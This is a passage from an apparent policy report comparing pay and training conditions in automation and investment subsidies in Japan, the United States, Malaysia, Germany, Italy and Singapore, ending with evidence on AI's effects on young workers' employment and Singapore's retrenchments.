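The timing of the pay rise is a weakness, because the law may be about to require much of it anyway. In 2026 only workplaces whose lowest wage is below the new regional minimum can apply, and they must raise pay in the weeks before that minimum takes effect. In another of the ministry's examples, the minimum goes from 1,040 to 1,090 yen on 1 October. A firm qualifies if it raises its lowest wage from 1,045 to 1,100 yen on 30 September, but not if it waits a day. The law would have required 45 of those 55 yen from 1 October, so the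 grant adds ten yen an hour and brings the rest forward by one day, plus any productivity gain from the equipment.

Compulsory rises of this size are normal. In August 2026 Tokyo's wage council recommended raising the minimum wage by 54 yen, to 1,280, in line with the national guideline, according to the Tokyo Labour Bureau's *Recommendation to Raise Tokyo's Minimum Wage by 54 Yen* (2026). The smallest grant requires a raise of only 50 yen. A Tokyo firm that paid the old minimum and chose the 90-yen option would pay 36 yen more than the new minimum, but another 54-yen increase in 2027 would bring the minimum above that wage.

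The subsidy has grown quickly. The labour ministry's performance indicators show 626 grants in fiscal 2020 and 13,603 in fiscal 2023, and its summary of the scheme shows 17,616 in fiscal 2024. About 90,000 workers got a pay rise through the 2023 grants, roughly seven per grant. The ministry treats that number as the scheme's outcome, although it includes rises that the law would have required anyway. Nobody appears to have compared these firms with similar ones that got no grant. Since 2026 the subsidy has no longer covered training costs, according to a regional version of the guide.

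### What happened when Japan set payroll targets

Larger grants require firms to make longer commitments. Japan's monozukuri ("making things") subsidy, its main equipment subsidy for small manufacturers, has helped firms buy machine tools, production software and robots. In its 2020 rounds it paid up to ¥10 million. Firms had to plan for their total payroll to grow by at least 1.5 per cent a year for three to five years, and the state could ask for part of the money back if they fell short.

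The Ministry of Finance's audit, *Productivity Subsidy for Manufacturing, Commerce and Services* (2025), checked whether firms had kept these promises. Of 317 firms that had reached the final year of their plans, 107 had missed the payroll target, and the agency in charge had not properly analysed why. The target was also low, since payroll across all 531 firms that reported that year grew by an average of 6.4 per cent a year, more than four times the required rate.

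Meeting the target did not always mean better pay. Of the 319 employers whose payroll had grown fast enough, 85 had hired more people but paid less per head. Payroll also included executive pay. One company comfortably met the target when its payroll rose from ¥126 million to ¥201 million, but ¥64 million of the increase went to executives. Its workforce grew from 37 to 51, and average employee pay fell by 20 per cent.

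Average pay can fall without anyone's pay being cut, since new staff often start on less. The Finance Ministry treated such cases as a flaw because the subsidy's stated purpose was to raise individual workers' pay. A payroll target that firms can meet by hiring might suit a government worried about displacement, provided it excludes executives' pay.

Japan's small-business agency agreed to drop the payroll test and raise the target for growth in pay per head to 3.5 per cent a year, 1.5 points above the central bank's 2 per cent inflation target, according to the Ministry of Finance's follow-up to the audit. These terms now apply to the subsidy that replaced the old one in 2026. It mainly supports new products, new markets and exports, so a firm that only wants to make its existing products more efficiently has to seek other support.

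SME Support Japan's *New Business and Manufacturing, Commerce and Services Subsidy* (2026) sets out the rules. The firm must announce its pay target to all staff or their representative before the grant is finalised, or lose the whole grant. It sends in accounts and wage ledgers so that officials can check the result. If pay per employee grows too slowly, the firm repays

grant × (1 − actual yearly growth ÷ promised yearly growth)

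and if pay does not grow at all, it repays everything. The state waives repayment after events beyond the firm's control, such as a natural disaster, or if the firm made an operating loss in most years of the plan and its value-added did not grow. A separate rule requires the lowest wage at the site to stay at least 30 yen above the regional minimum every year.

This is a clawback with a published formula, which Singapore's CTC Grant appears to lack, but a firm can still save money by missing its wage target. For example, a firm with 20 employees earning an average of ¥4 million a year might receive a ¥10 million grant and promise to raise wages by 3.5 per cent a year for three years. If it raises them by only 2.8 per cent a year, it misses the target by a fifth and repays ¥2 million, but it spends about ¥3.5 million less on wages over the three years than it promised.

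The firm could spend even less, because the formula compares only the first and last years and counts bonuses as pay. It could let wages grow by 2.8 per cent a year and then, in the final year, share a one-off bonus of about ¥1.8 million among the staff. It would meet the target and keep the whole grant, and pay could fall back the year after. For this reason, the Finance Ministry had recommended assessing regular pay and bonuses separately. The reforms that followed the audit now require firms to report the two separately, but the 2026 test still adds them together.

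### Do Japan's subsidies for saving labour raise pay?

Japan also subsidises automation directly. One scheme for small firms pays for equipment tailored to a workplace, such as a packing machine for an online shop or an AI system that inspects car parts, according to the leaflet *Small Business Labour-Saving Investment Subsidy*. The scheme has a productivity growth target of 4 per cent a year, and in 2025 it required payroll to grow by 2 per cent a year. A seventh round opened in 2026, according to SME Support Japan's *Labour-Saving Investment Subsidy for Small Businesses* (2026).

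A much larger scheme pays small and mid-sized firms up to a third of the cost of new plants and equipment, capped at ¥5 billion. Its stated aims are to relieve labour shortages and raise pay. In the first four rounds, firms promised to raise pay per head on the project by roughly 3 to 4.5 per cent a year for three years after the project ended. For 2026 the target is 5 per cent, and a firm that misses it must repay the subsidy in proportion to the shortfall, according to the overview *Large-Scale Growth Investment Subsidy*. The government does not publish the names of firms that miss their targets.

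The Ministry of Finance's audit of this scheme, *Subsidy for Large-Scale Growth Investment* (2026), surveyed all 412 firms that had won support. Half of the 311 that answered said the subsidy had nothing to do with their recent pay rises. Another 41 per cent said they would have given smaller rises without it, and 9 per cent said they would have given none. Firms that have just received public money have reason to credit it, so the true effect may be smaller. But the survey covered recent years, when most firms were still building and the pay target did not yet apply, so it provides little evidence of what the target itself will do.

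Firms have up to six years, counting from the budget year, before officials judge whether they have met the target. Until then they only have to avoid cutting wages. The audit obtained pay figures from 68 firms at least a year into their projects. Their median rise was 3.27 per cent a year, slightly below the base-pay rises of roughly 3.5 per cent that unions at smaller companies won in 2025 and 2026. The 68 firms had promised a median rise of 5 per cent a year for later.

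Some of the investment would probably have happened without the subsidy. After deducting their debts and a reserve of two months' sales, 21 of the 311 firms had more cash than their entire project cost. The Finance Ministry wants to exclude firms that can pay for their own projects. The ministry has an interest in finding waste because it has to fund the subsidies, but the cash figures come from the firms' own accounts.

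Better studies exist for the older manufacturing subsidy, though they do not measure pay. Because reviewers score each application, economists can compare firms just above and just below the cut-off, which should be similar. *The Impact of Subsidies for Small and Medium-sized Firms in Japan* (Sekizawa, Makioka and Yamaguchi, 2020) made this comparison and found no significant difference in value-added, value-added per worker, employment or capital. *Analysis of the Effects of the Monozukuri Subsidy* (Inoue, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) found no robust effect on sales in a later round. It also found that many recipients had probably misreported their figures, sometimes by adding or dropping a digit, which badly distorted average sales growth.

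These comparisons probably understate the effect. Sakashita, Sumiya and colleagues (2022), in *Points to Note When Evaluating Subsidy Policies*, showed that firms just below the cut-off were more likely than the winners to win a later round, so some of the comparison group was subsidised too. Hashimoto and Hirasawa (2021), in *Analysis of the Effects of the Monozukuri Subsidy*, instead matched subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones. Output rose at subsidised firms, but output per worker did not, because they had hired more people. The Finnish and American studies found the same pattern. If this pattern holds more widely, a target for pay per head would require firms to raise pay per worker even though the machines had not raised output per worker.

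All these studies cover grants from 2012 to 2015, before the payroll rule that the Finance Ministry audited. Nobody seems to have tested what Japan's pay conditions add.

### The American tax credit that grows fivefold

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave American clean-energy projects a small tax credit, which is five times as large if the project meets two conditions. Builders and mechanics must earn at least the prevailing wage, which the Department of Labor sets for each trade in each area, and apprentices from registered programmes must do a set share of the work. Projects under one megawatt and those that began construction before 29 January 2023 get the full credit without meeting either condition, according to the IRS, the federal tax authority.

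*Inflation Reduction Act*, by the accounting firm CLA, explains that developers of many projects choose between a credit of 6 per cent and one of 30 per cent. On a solar farm costing US$100 million, the difference is US$24 million. If wages make up US$15 million of that cost and the prevailing rate raises them by a fifth, the developer spends another US$3 million to gain US$24 million. Hardly any developer therefore has reason to refuse to pay the prevailing rate.

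Before the Act, solar projects could already get a credit of 26 per cent with no wage condition. Congress in effect made most of an existing subsidy conditional, which costs much less than offering a new one. The apparent cost to the state of eight dollars for each extra dollar of wages is therefore an overstatement. Where builders already earned union rates, the extra money is deadweight, because they would have earned the same without it.

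A developer that breaks the rules can usually keep the full credit by making correction payments to the workers and paying a penalty to the IRS, according to The Tax Adviser. Under the Act, the workers get what they were owed plus interest, and the penalty is normally US$5,000 for each underpaid worker. Both amounts rise if the developer ignored the rules deliberately. The law firm Fredrikson reports that developers have responded by passing the obligations to their contractors, with steep consequences for those that fail to comply. The tax authority cannot visit every building site, but it can rely on developers to police contractors because the developers have millions of dollars at stake.

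The wage rule covers construction and repair workers but not the people who later run the plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) Wage and Apprenticeship Requirements* (2026) counts 21 energy tax provisions, of which ten have both wage and apprenticeship conditions and two have only the wage condition. Five business credits have neither, including one for making batteries and solar panels, so a battery factory can claim that credit regardless of what it pays its production staff.

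Unlike Singapore's grants, the apprenticeship condition requires employers to give work to people who are still learning a trade. The rule suits construction because the industry has registered apprenticeships with set wages and hours. Accounting and software have far fewer such apprenticeships in the United States.

No study appears to have measured how the two conditions changed pay, costs or building times. A simple comparison of projects before and after January 2023 would be misleading, because developers had good reason to start early to avoid the rules. The IRS also did not issue final regulations until June 2024, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so developers worked from preliminary guidance for the first year and a half.

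In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that set new limits on the credits (Gibson Dunn, *Focus on Clean Energy Tax Provisions*, 2025). Wind and solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026 must now be running by the end of 2027 to get the main credits. The wage conditions still apply to projects that qualify, but a developer that can no longer get the credit has no reason to meet them. A licence condition, like the one behind Singapore's wage ladder for cleaners, would have continued to apply without the subsidy.

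### Chip factories and promises of jobs

The CHIPS and Science Act, also passed in 2022, provided US$39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing. Funded projects had to pay construction workers prevailing wages, and companies had to submit plans for recruiting and training staff. Those asking for more than US$150 million also had to explain how they would provide child care. The Department of Commerce negotiated each award separately and paid in instalments as the company reached agreed milestones.

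Such terms are easy to renegotiate. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already awarded. The revised deal removed earlier project milestones and gave Intel US$5.7 billion sooner than planned. No one seems to have evaluated the programme's effects on pay or training, and many of the factories are still new or unfinished.

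American states have a longer record of paying companies for promised jobs. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies and concluded that incentives had changed between 2 and 25 per cent of companies' decisions about where to invest or expand, which means that in at least three cases out of four the company would have made the same choice without the money.

Wisconsin's deal with the electronics maker Foxconn shows why the timing of payment matters. In 2017 the state offered almost US$3 billion in tax credits for a factory that was supposed to employ up to 13,000 people. Foxconn hired far fewer people than planned and changed its plans for the factory. Because the credits depended on hiring and investment, the state refused to pay them, and in 2021 the two sides agreed on a new contract worth up to US$80 million for 1,454 jobs. But local governments had already spent heavily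 on land, roads and water pipes for the original factory, and the hiring conditions could not recover that money.

### Malaysia's voluntary wage policy

Malaysia borrowed the idea of its Progressive Wage Policy from Singapore but made it voluntary. Employers who join raise pay in line with official guidelines and train their workers, and the government pays them a fixed sum per worker. ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, contrasts this with Singapore's mandatory wage ladders and its wage credit, which refunds a percentage of the pay rise. The Malaysian payment depends on training as well as pay, so employers must do more to receive it than to receive Singapore's wage credit.

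Malaysia's government ran a pilot of its Progressive Wage Policy from June 2024 with a target of 1,000 firms, according to a presentation by PE Research. The pilot attracted 1,077 employer registrations (Human Resources Online, *Malaysia records 1,077 employer registrations under its Progressive Wage Policy pilot project*). The economy ministry judged it a success because participants earned RM200 to RM250 more than "current standards" (Viet Nam News, *Promising start to Malaysia's new wage policy*, 2025). The full programme began in January 2025 with RM200 million and aimed to reach 50,000 workers (The Star, *Strengthening Workers' Rights, Enhancing Productivity*, 2025).

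Take-up was slow at first, with only 1,167 employers and 13,403 workers joining between January and early September (The Sun Daily, *Over 13,400 workers join Malaysia's Progressive Wage Policy since January*, 2025). It then accelerated, reaching 4,025 employers and 51,363 workers by the end of 2025. Another 1,885 employers had applied but not raised pay as required (The Sun Malaysia, *Over 51,000 workers benefit from progressive wage policy*, 2026). Bernama (2026) gave the same totals for June 2026, so either nobody had joined in five months or the ministry was repeating an old count.

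By then the government had paid employers RM64 million, or about RM1,250 per worker, compared with the RM4,000 per worker allowed in the original budget. The policy therefore met its target for less than a third of the planned cost, though some employers may still have had claims to make.

The government's main result is a 16 per cent rise in the median wage of entry-level workers in the programme, but it has not published a comparison with similar workers outside it. During 2025 Malaysia raised its national minimum wage from RM1,500 to RM1,700, or 13 per cent, so employers may have had to give part of the 16 per cent rise anyway. The employers who joined may also have been those already planning to raise wages.

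The training condition seems to have worked less well. The deputy human resources minister acknowledged in parliament that small employers often failed to meet it and that many did not know about the free or low-cost options online, according to RinggitPlus' *Over 51,000 Workers Benefit From Progressive Wage Policy As Of End 2025*. Some employers also struggled with the minimum 6 per cent pay rise. Small companies made up half of the employers claiming the incentive, so the training condition was weakest among the policy's main users.

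Malaysia's Progressive Wage Policy is still voluntary. In February 2026 the economy minister said the current pay guidelines run until 2027 and that he would look at how the policy could continue (Bernama's *4,025 Employers, 51,363 Employees Join Progressive Wage Policy as at End-2025* (2026)).

### Who gets the money when a firm breaks its promise?

The table compares the main schemes under their latest rules.

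| Scheme | What the state subsidises | What the firm promises | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Business Improvement Subsidy | Three quarters or four fifths of equipment costs, up to ¥6 million | To raise the lowest wage by at least 50 yen an hour | A regional labour bureau, before it pays | The firm gets no grant |
| Japan: successor to the manufacturing subsidy | Half or two thirds of the cost of new products, new markets or exports | To raise pay per employee by 3.5 per cent a year | The subsidy office, from accounts and wage ledgers | Repayment in proportion to the shortfall |
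| Japan: large-scale investment subsidy | Up to a third of the cost of plants and equipment | To raise pay per head by 5 per cent a year for three years | The subsidy office, from the firm's yearly reports | Repayment in proportion to the shortfall |
| United States: clean-energy credits | Typically 30 per cent of a project's cost instead of 6 | Prevailing wages and a share of work for apprentices | The IRS, and developers who check their contractors | Back pay for workers and a penalty, or four fifths of the credit |
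| Malaysia: Progressive Wage Policy | A fixed sum for each worker who gets a rise | A rise of at least 6 per cent, and training | The human resources ministry, when the employer claims | The employer gets no payment |

Only the American rule compensates workers when their employer fails to meet the pay condition. A Japanese manufacturer that misses its pay target repays the state, and the employees who were told to expect a rise get nothing. American construction workers can receive the missing wages with interest, which also gives them a reason to report an employer that underpays. Japan could copy this by giving the firm's staff part of each repayment.

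None of the pay tests in the table accounts for job losses, and a firm can even move closer to Japan's target for pay per head by dismissing its lower-paid workers. A firm with 15 employees on ¥4 million a year and five on ¥3 million could dismiss the five and raise its average pay by 6.7 per cent, from ¥3.75 million to ¥4 million, without giving anyone a raise. That is more than half the increase needed to meet a three-year target of 3.5 per cent a year.

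## Does the required training help workers whose jobs change or disappear?

A wage requirement does nothing for workers once they are dismissed, but they keep any training the firm has given them. For them, training may therefore be the most valuable promise a firm can make.

The number of people a firm trains is a poor guide to how much the training helps workers. Suppose a firm with a grant trains 100 employees but would have trained 80 of them anyway. The grant has added training for 20 people. If that training helps five of them earn more or keep a job they would have lost, the grant has helped five people, not 100. Governments mostly publish the number of people trained. For some programmes, economists have estimated how much training the grant added or how much it helped workers, but seldom both for the same programme.

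### Why would a government pay for training at work?

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished skills useful to only one employer from general skills that other employers also value. A logistics firm that spends $5,000 teaching a clerk data analysis may lose the clerk to a rival that can offer a higher salary because it didn't pay for the training. The firm may therefore skip the course, even if it would soon pay for itself. The clerk could pay instead, but may not have $5,000 or be able to borrow it. Citino and Fenizia, who study Italian apprenticeships, note that subsidies can in principle correct such failures.

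This argument applies poorly to the training that comes with a new machine. The firm has to provide that training anyway, and much of what the operator learns is of little use elsewhere. The firm can also relabel training it already gives. For example, if a supervisor spends an afternoon showing a colleague the new software, the firm can call it a course by adding a syllabus and an attendance sheet.

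Studies have found that much of the training employer subsidies pay for would have happened anyway. From 2002, the British government offered employers in parts of England free courses for low-qualified staff and compensation for the working hours those staff missed. In *Providing Employers with Incentives to Train Low-Skilled Workers* (2011), Abramovsky and colleagues compared these areas with others and found no statistically significant increase in training over the first three years.

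Dutch employers could claim an extra tax deduction for training staff aged 40 or over. Leuven and Oosterbeek (2004), in *Evaluating the Effect of Tax Deductions on Training*, found that workers just above 40 were 15 to 20 per cent more likely to receive training than those just below. But this was mainly because employers had postponed courses until their staff turned 40.

Italy's New Skills Fund, which pays for working hours that employees spend in training, had a more encouraging result. Angotti, Carolla and colleagues (2024) compared firms that used the fund with similar firms that did not, and found that the fund raised participating firms' investment in training. Small firms often did not know about the fund.

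### Germany pays wages during retraining

Germany's Qualifizierungsgeld ("qualification allowance") began in April 2024. It supports employees who need new skills because their industry is changing, and who can stay with the same firm if they learn them. The federal employment agency replaces part of the worker's pay during the course, and the employer pays for the course, according to the agency's instructions to its staff (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *Fachliche Weisungen Qualifizierungsgeld*, 2024).

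At least a fifth of the workforce must need retraining because of the change, or a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees. The firm must also have an agreement with its works council or a union on the retraining, although firms with fewer than ten employees can submit a written declaration instead. The course must last more than 120 hours. The allowance is 60 per cent of the net pay the worker loses, or 67 per cent for parents. Someone who normally takes home €2,500 a month and trains full-time would receive €1,500, or €1,675 with a child, unless the employer tops it up.

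These rules make relabelling hard. A few days with a supplier's technician would not reach 120 hours, and a firm that pays the course fees has little reason to choose a useless course. There could still be deadweight, because the state may now cover part of participants' pay for a long course that the firm had already planned.

Take-up figures and evaluations of the allowance are hard to find. Only roughly one German employee in a thousand started training each year under the country's older subsidies, even after a law made them more widely available in 2019. The government told the Bundestag that about 31,600 people started subsidised training in 2018, 34,600 in 2019 and 34,000 in 2021.

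### Italy's tax credit for digital training

Italy subsidised machines and training separately, so economists can compare firms that took both subsidies with firms that took only the machine subsidy. From 2018 to 2022, any company could claim a tax credit for training its staff in digital technologies such as robotics, cloud computing or data analysis. In 2020 the credit covered 50 per cent of eligible costs for small firms, 40 per cent for medium-sized firms and 30 per cent for large firms, up to €250,000 or €300,000 a year, according to Cedefop's *Training tax credit 4.0*.

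Eligible costs included employees' wages during training. If ten machine operators on €20 an hour each spent 40 hours learning to use new equipment, their wages alone came to €8,000. A small firm could claim €4,000 of that, even though it might have had to train the operators anyway.

Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists no figures for take-up of Italy's training credit. Caloffi, Gastaldi and colleagues (2024) give some indication in *The effects of Italy's Industry 4.0 adoption and training program*. Among manufacturers that first took the investment incentive in 2017, they counted 18,630 that used only that incentive and 1,963 that also used the training credit, so fewer than one in ten used both.

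Caloffi and colleagues matched these firms with manufacturers that had used neither, by sector, region, age and earlier employment, wages and value-added, and followed all of them until 2021. Firms that only invested hired more people and produced more per worker, and their average pay may also have risen. Firms that invested and trained also hired more people, but overall showed no clear gain in output per worker or average pay. Compared with investment alone, adding training temporarily reduced value-added and wages.

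These results do not establish that the courses made workers less productive. Workers produce nothing while they are in class, and firms may have chosen training because they faced a harder reorganisation, which matching on past accounts would not detect. When the researchers separated small projects from large ones, output per worker did rise somewhat at firms that trained, by about as much as at firms that did not. Average pay also cannot show what happened to the people who took the courses. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the training credit improved on the subsidy for machines.

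The training may also have had few displaced workers to help. The Banca d'Italia and Ministero dell'Economia e delle Finanze's *Piano Transizione 4.0* (2026), an official evaluation of the later tax credit for machinery, estimates that the credit raised employment at the firms that used it by 0.7 to 3.4 per cent, and finds no systematic change in the kinds of workers they employed. Each extra job cost between €109,000 and €270,000, several times as much as under Finland's machinery grants.

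### What stands behind Singapore's "nine in ten"?

Under Singapore's Career Conversion Programmes, the state pays up to 70 per cent of a worker's salary while an employer trains them for a different kind of job. It pays up to 90 per cent for people who are at least 40 or have been unemployed for a long time, and both rates are subject to a monthly cap. One version of the scheme trains new hires and another retrains a firm's existing staff for redesigned jobs, but most of the available evidence concerns new hires. The training can be fairly light. SNEF's *Career Conversion Programmes* describes a programme for professionals in smaller firms that consists of structured on-the-job training and, for new hires, a three-day workshop.

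According to the Economic Strategy Review, the programmes have helped more than 60,000 people move into new roles, over 6,000 of them in 2025. About nine in ten were still employed two years after they started. These figures don't show how many would have been employed without the programmes.

*Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme* (2025), published in the Economic Survey of Singapore by Ministry of Manpower economists Zhang Xuyao and Juliana Ng, estimated how the programme affected employment among new hires. It compared about 17,900 people who joined between 2017 and 2022 with similar people who started a new job at about the same time without the programme. After two years, 90.3 per cent of participants were employed, compared with 86.6 per cent of the other group. By this estimate, the programme kept about four more people in work for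 every 100 who took part, and another 86 or so would have been employed without it.

The study left out participants who spent less than three months with the company that hired them, so its results don't include the placements that failed fastest. It also compared participants only with people who had found a job. If the salary support led a firm to hire someone who would otherwise have stayed unemployed, the estimate doesn't include that benefit.

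Participants' wages were also 2.5 per cent higher than the comparison group's in the year they joined, and around 6 per cent higher in each of the next four years. People aged 40 and over gained 8.8 per cent, against 5.7 per cent for younger participants. Gains were also larger for those outside professional, managerial and technical jobs. Some of the wage gain may come from changing employers, because Zhang and Ng required the comparison group to have started a new job when measuring employment but not when measuring wages.

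The benefit is real but expensive. If the state pays 70 per cent of a $4,000 monthly salary for six months, it spends $16,800. A 6 per cent raise gives the worker an extra $240 a month, so the raise would have to last almost six years to match that spending.

The study does not cover existing staff, the workers a firm would be most likely to retrain when it automates. The nine-in-ten figure is therefore weak evidence for the training conditions in automation grants, even though it is backed by a proper comparison group for new hires.

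In August 2026 Hamid Razak, an MP, asked whether the government tracks people who retrain and end up in lower-paid jobs. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) said that about seven in ten Career Conversion participants earned more than in their last job, so about three in ten earned the same or less. It gave no comparison group. It also said that about half the trainees in the SkillsFuture Career Transition Programme found new roles or employment within six months of finishing. The two programmes are hard to compare because the Career Transition Programme trains people before they have a job offer, while Career Conversion participants already have an employer when they start.

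### Do longer courses work better?

Government economists have evaluated several courses in SkillsFuture, Singapore's national programme for adult learning. Adults who completed a post-diploma qualification earned 4.6 to 10.8 per cent more than similar people who had not taken one, or about $300 to $540 a month, according to the Economic Survey of Singapore (2024). Single WSQ certificates, however, barely raised wages.

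But short courses seem to help people who are out of work. An earlier article in the Economic Survey of Singapore found that a single certificate made them 3.5 percentage points more likely to have a job the following year, compared with 2.6 points for a full qualification. A short course may be enough to get someone hired without making them much more productive.

Training that employers choose is closer to what a grant requires. The Economic Survey of Singapore (2021) estimated that when a firm sponsored training for an additional 10 per cent of its local workers, its labour productivity was 2.2 per cent higher on average over two years, its revenue 0.7 per cent higher over four, and its local employment 0.5 per cent higher. The productivity figure looks too large to come from the courses alone. In a firm of 100 people, ten more trainees would each have to become about 22 per cent more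 productive to raise the firm's average by that much. Firms that send more staff on courses are probably improving other things at the same time.

### Retraining for AI, or away from it?

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of retraining for people in jobs exposed to AI, suggests that they gain most by moving to less exposed work. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not it already does. The study used 2012 to 2024 records from the main US federal training programme. The most common exposed jobs in the study were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, one of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025). Movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed.

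The researchers matched people who received training with similar people who had asked for help but got only job-search assistance. Before 2020, training raised the pay of people from exposed jobs by about US$1,000 a quarter. In 2022 to 2024, the gain was US$3,000 a quarter. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to new courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

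In an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2023, trainees from exposed jobs gained US$1,470 a quarter on average, but those who aimed for another AI-intensive job gained about US$1,040. Hyman and colleagues also estimated that in 25 to 40 per cent of occupations, workers could retrain for more AI-intensive work and earn more.

These figures overstate what an exposed worker can expect from training. In the earlier version, the researchers included only people with earnings in all six quarters studied, three before the programme and three after, which left out anyone who trained for a year and never found work. Local offices had also recorded the necessary occupation codes for only 22 per cent of training spells, though the people with codes resembled those without. Caseworkers must approve each applicant for training and may favour those with better prospects.

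The recent gains may also have depended on how easy it was to find a job. In the earlier version, the researchers linked the gains to tight labour markets, in which employers hire people they would normally turn away. A wave of AI layoffs would leave more retrained people competing for fewer openings.

Many workers exposed to AI may cope without much help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 34.7 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, and rates 23.9 million of them as better placed than the typical worker to change jobs. Another 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. A training scheme that treats all exposed workers alike would therefore spend much of its money on people who need it least.

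### Training for a whole sector

Randomised trials give stronger evidence that training can work, because a lottery decides which applicants get a place. The programmes with the best results train people for a group of employers in a growing sector rather than for one firm. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz and colleagues reviewed American trials of such programmes for low-wage workers. Earnings rose by anywhere from a little over a tenth to more than a third, largely because participants moved into better-paid kinds of work, not just because more of them had jobs.

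Besides teaching a course, these programmes select applicants for basic skills and motivation, offer qualifications that several employers recognise, and help with job searches and problems such as transport. Their results do not apply to a training clause in an automation grant, which may require only that a firm's own staff learn its new system. The selection also often excludes people with weak basic skills, who may need the most help.

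### Will skills for today's AI tools last?

Singapore aims to train 100,000 workers to use AI fluently in their own fields. The Ministry of Manpower's *Partnering Businesses And Workers To Thrive In A Changed World* also promises six months of free access to premium AI tools to people who take selected courses. Practicing with a real product is a sensible way to learn, but the product may be quite different a year later.

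The Economic Strategy Review cites an estimate that skills have an average half-life of less than five years, and as little as 2.5 years in some technology fields. Taken literally, a skill with a half-life of 2.5 years would lose three quarters of its value in five years. The term is more a figure of speech than a measurement, since nobody can measure how much of a skill is left, but research on graduates also suggests that skills lose value. Deming and Noray, in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), found that American graduates in technology-intensive subjects have the largest pay advantage when they start work, and that it shrinks as employers come to want newer skills.

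Some parts of an AI course should stay useful longer than others. An accounts clerk who learns which buttons to press in one invoicing program will have to learn again when the firm replaces it. Knowing why an invoice might be wrong and how to check the program's answer will still help with the next program, though this knowledge can become less useful if later software makes fewer errors or checks its own work. At SBS Transit, a Diagnostic Expert's understanding of why bus batteries fail will probably remain useful after the current version of the monitoring software is replaced.

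The Economic Strategy Review also proposes "career bridges" to move people from threatened occupations into safer ones. In one example, a data entry clerk becomes a patient service executive, who registers patients and helps coordinate their care. This is consistent with what Hyman and colleagues found, but it doesn't suit a grant whose conditions bind the clerk's current employer. A logistics firm that automates data entry has little reason to pay to train a clerk for a job in health care.

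## How well would the model hold up against faster and broader automation?

Most of the job losses that people fear from AI had not happened by late 2026. Judging how Singapore's model would cope with them therefore means relying on early signs from the United States and Singapore, and working out how the rules would operate if AI replaced far more work than earlier machines did.

### What has AI done to jobs so far?

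The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and measured how employment changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups between 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, and this shortfall had grown from 15 per cent in July 2025.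 Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more, and the decline did not show up in base pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mainly use it as a helper.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is wider among ADP's clients than in national surveys. Trends in exposed and less exposed occupations also differed somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

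Meng and Chen (2026) offer the most serious challenge in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Using official American data up to the end of 2025, they measured how far young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen behind their employment elsewhere, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. They found a relative decline of about 16 per cent. But the same calculation gives declines of about 15 and 18 per cent for the recessions of 2001 and 2008 and their aftermath, long before chatbots could do office work. A second official dataset shows a decline of about 12 per cent. When they give every occupation and state equal weight, that falls to 2 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

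In the declines after 2001 and 2008, exposed industries lost older workers too, but in the recent one the number of older workers seems to have held up. AI that does junior tasks would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary hiring freeze, because it spares people who already have jobs.

Studies of individual firms also disagree. Meng and Chen cite one that found American firms hired fewer juniors after adopting AI, a Danish study that found no such decline, and another that linked Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports an argument that some of the apparent losses among juniors come from a general slowdown in hiring. Job advertisements cannot resolve this disagreement, because AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

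Young Americans probably are finding it harder to get into exposed jobs, and AI is a plausible cause that nobody has yet proved.

### Who is losing work in Singapore?

Employers in Singapore retrenched 4,800 people in the third quarter of 2026, the most since late 2020, according to preliminary figures in *Retrenchments in Singapore inch up in Q3 2026* (Lim, 2026). That is 2 in every 1,000 employees. Total employment grew by 27,700 in the same quarter, mostly among foreigners, and unemployment stayed at 2.0 per cent.

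NTUC's leader said in October that retrenchment rates were similar to those of the pandemic, as Ng reported. This is an exaggeration. Quarterly retrenchments ranged from 5,640 to 9,120 during the pandemic and from 5,980 to 12,760 during the global financial crisis, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's labor market continues to expand in Q2 despite global uncertainty* (2026). The recent losses are unusual because they came in a boom. The economy grew by 5.9 per cent in the year to the second quarter, when professionals, degree holders and workers in their 50s were the worst hit, according to Khanna's *Singapore’s labour market has a new vulnerable group* (2026).

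Singapore's statistics group professionals, managers, executives and technicians together ("professionals" from here on). In the Ministry of Manpower's *Labour Market Report First Quarter 2026*, the retrenchment rate was 2.6 per 1,000 for resident professionals, 0.7 for clerical, sales and service workers, and 0.3 for production workers, drivers, cleaners and labourers. The rate for clerical workers alone, much of whose work is exposed to AI, may be higher than 0.7, because the ministry counts them together with shop and service staff.

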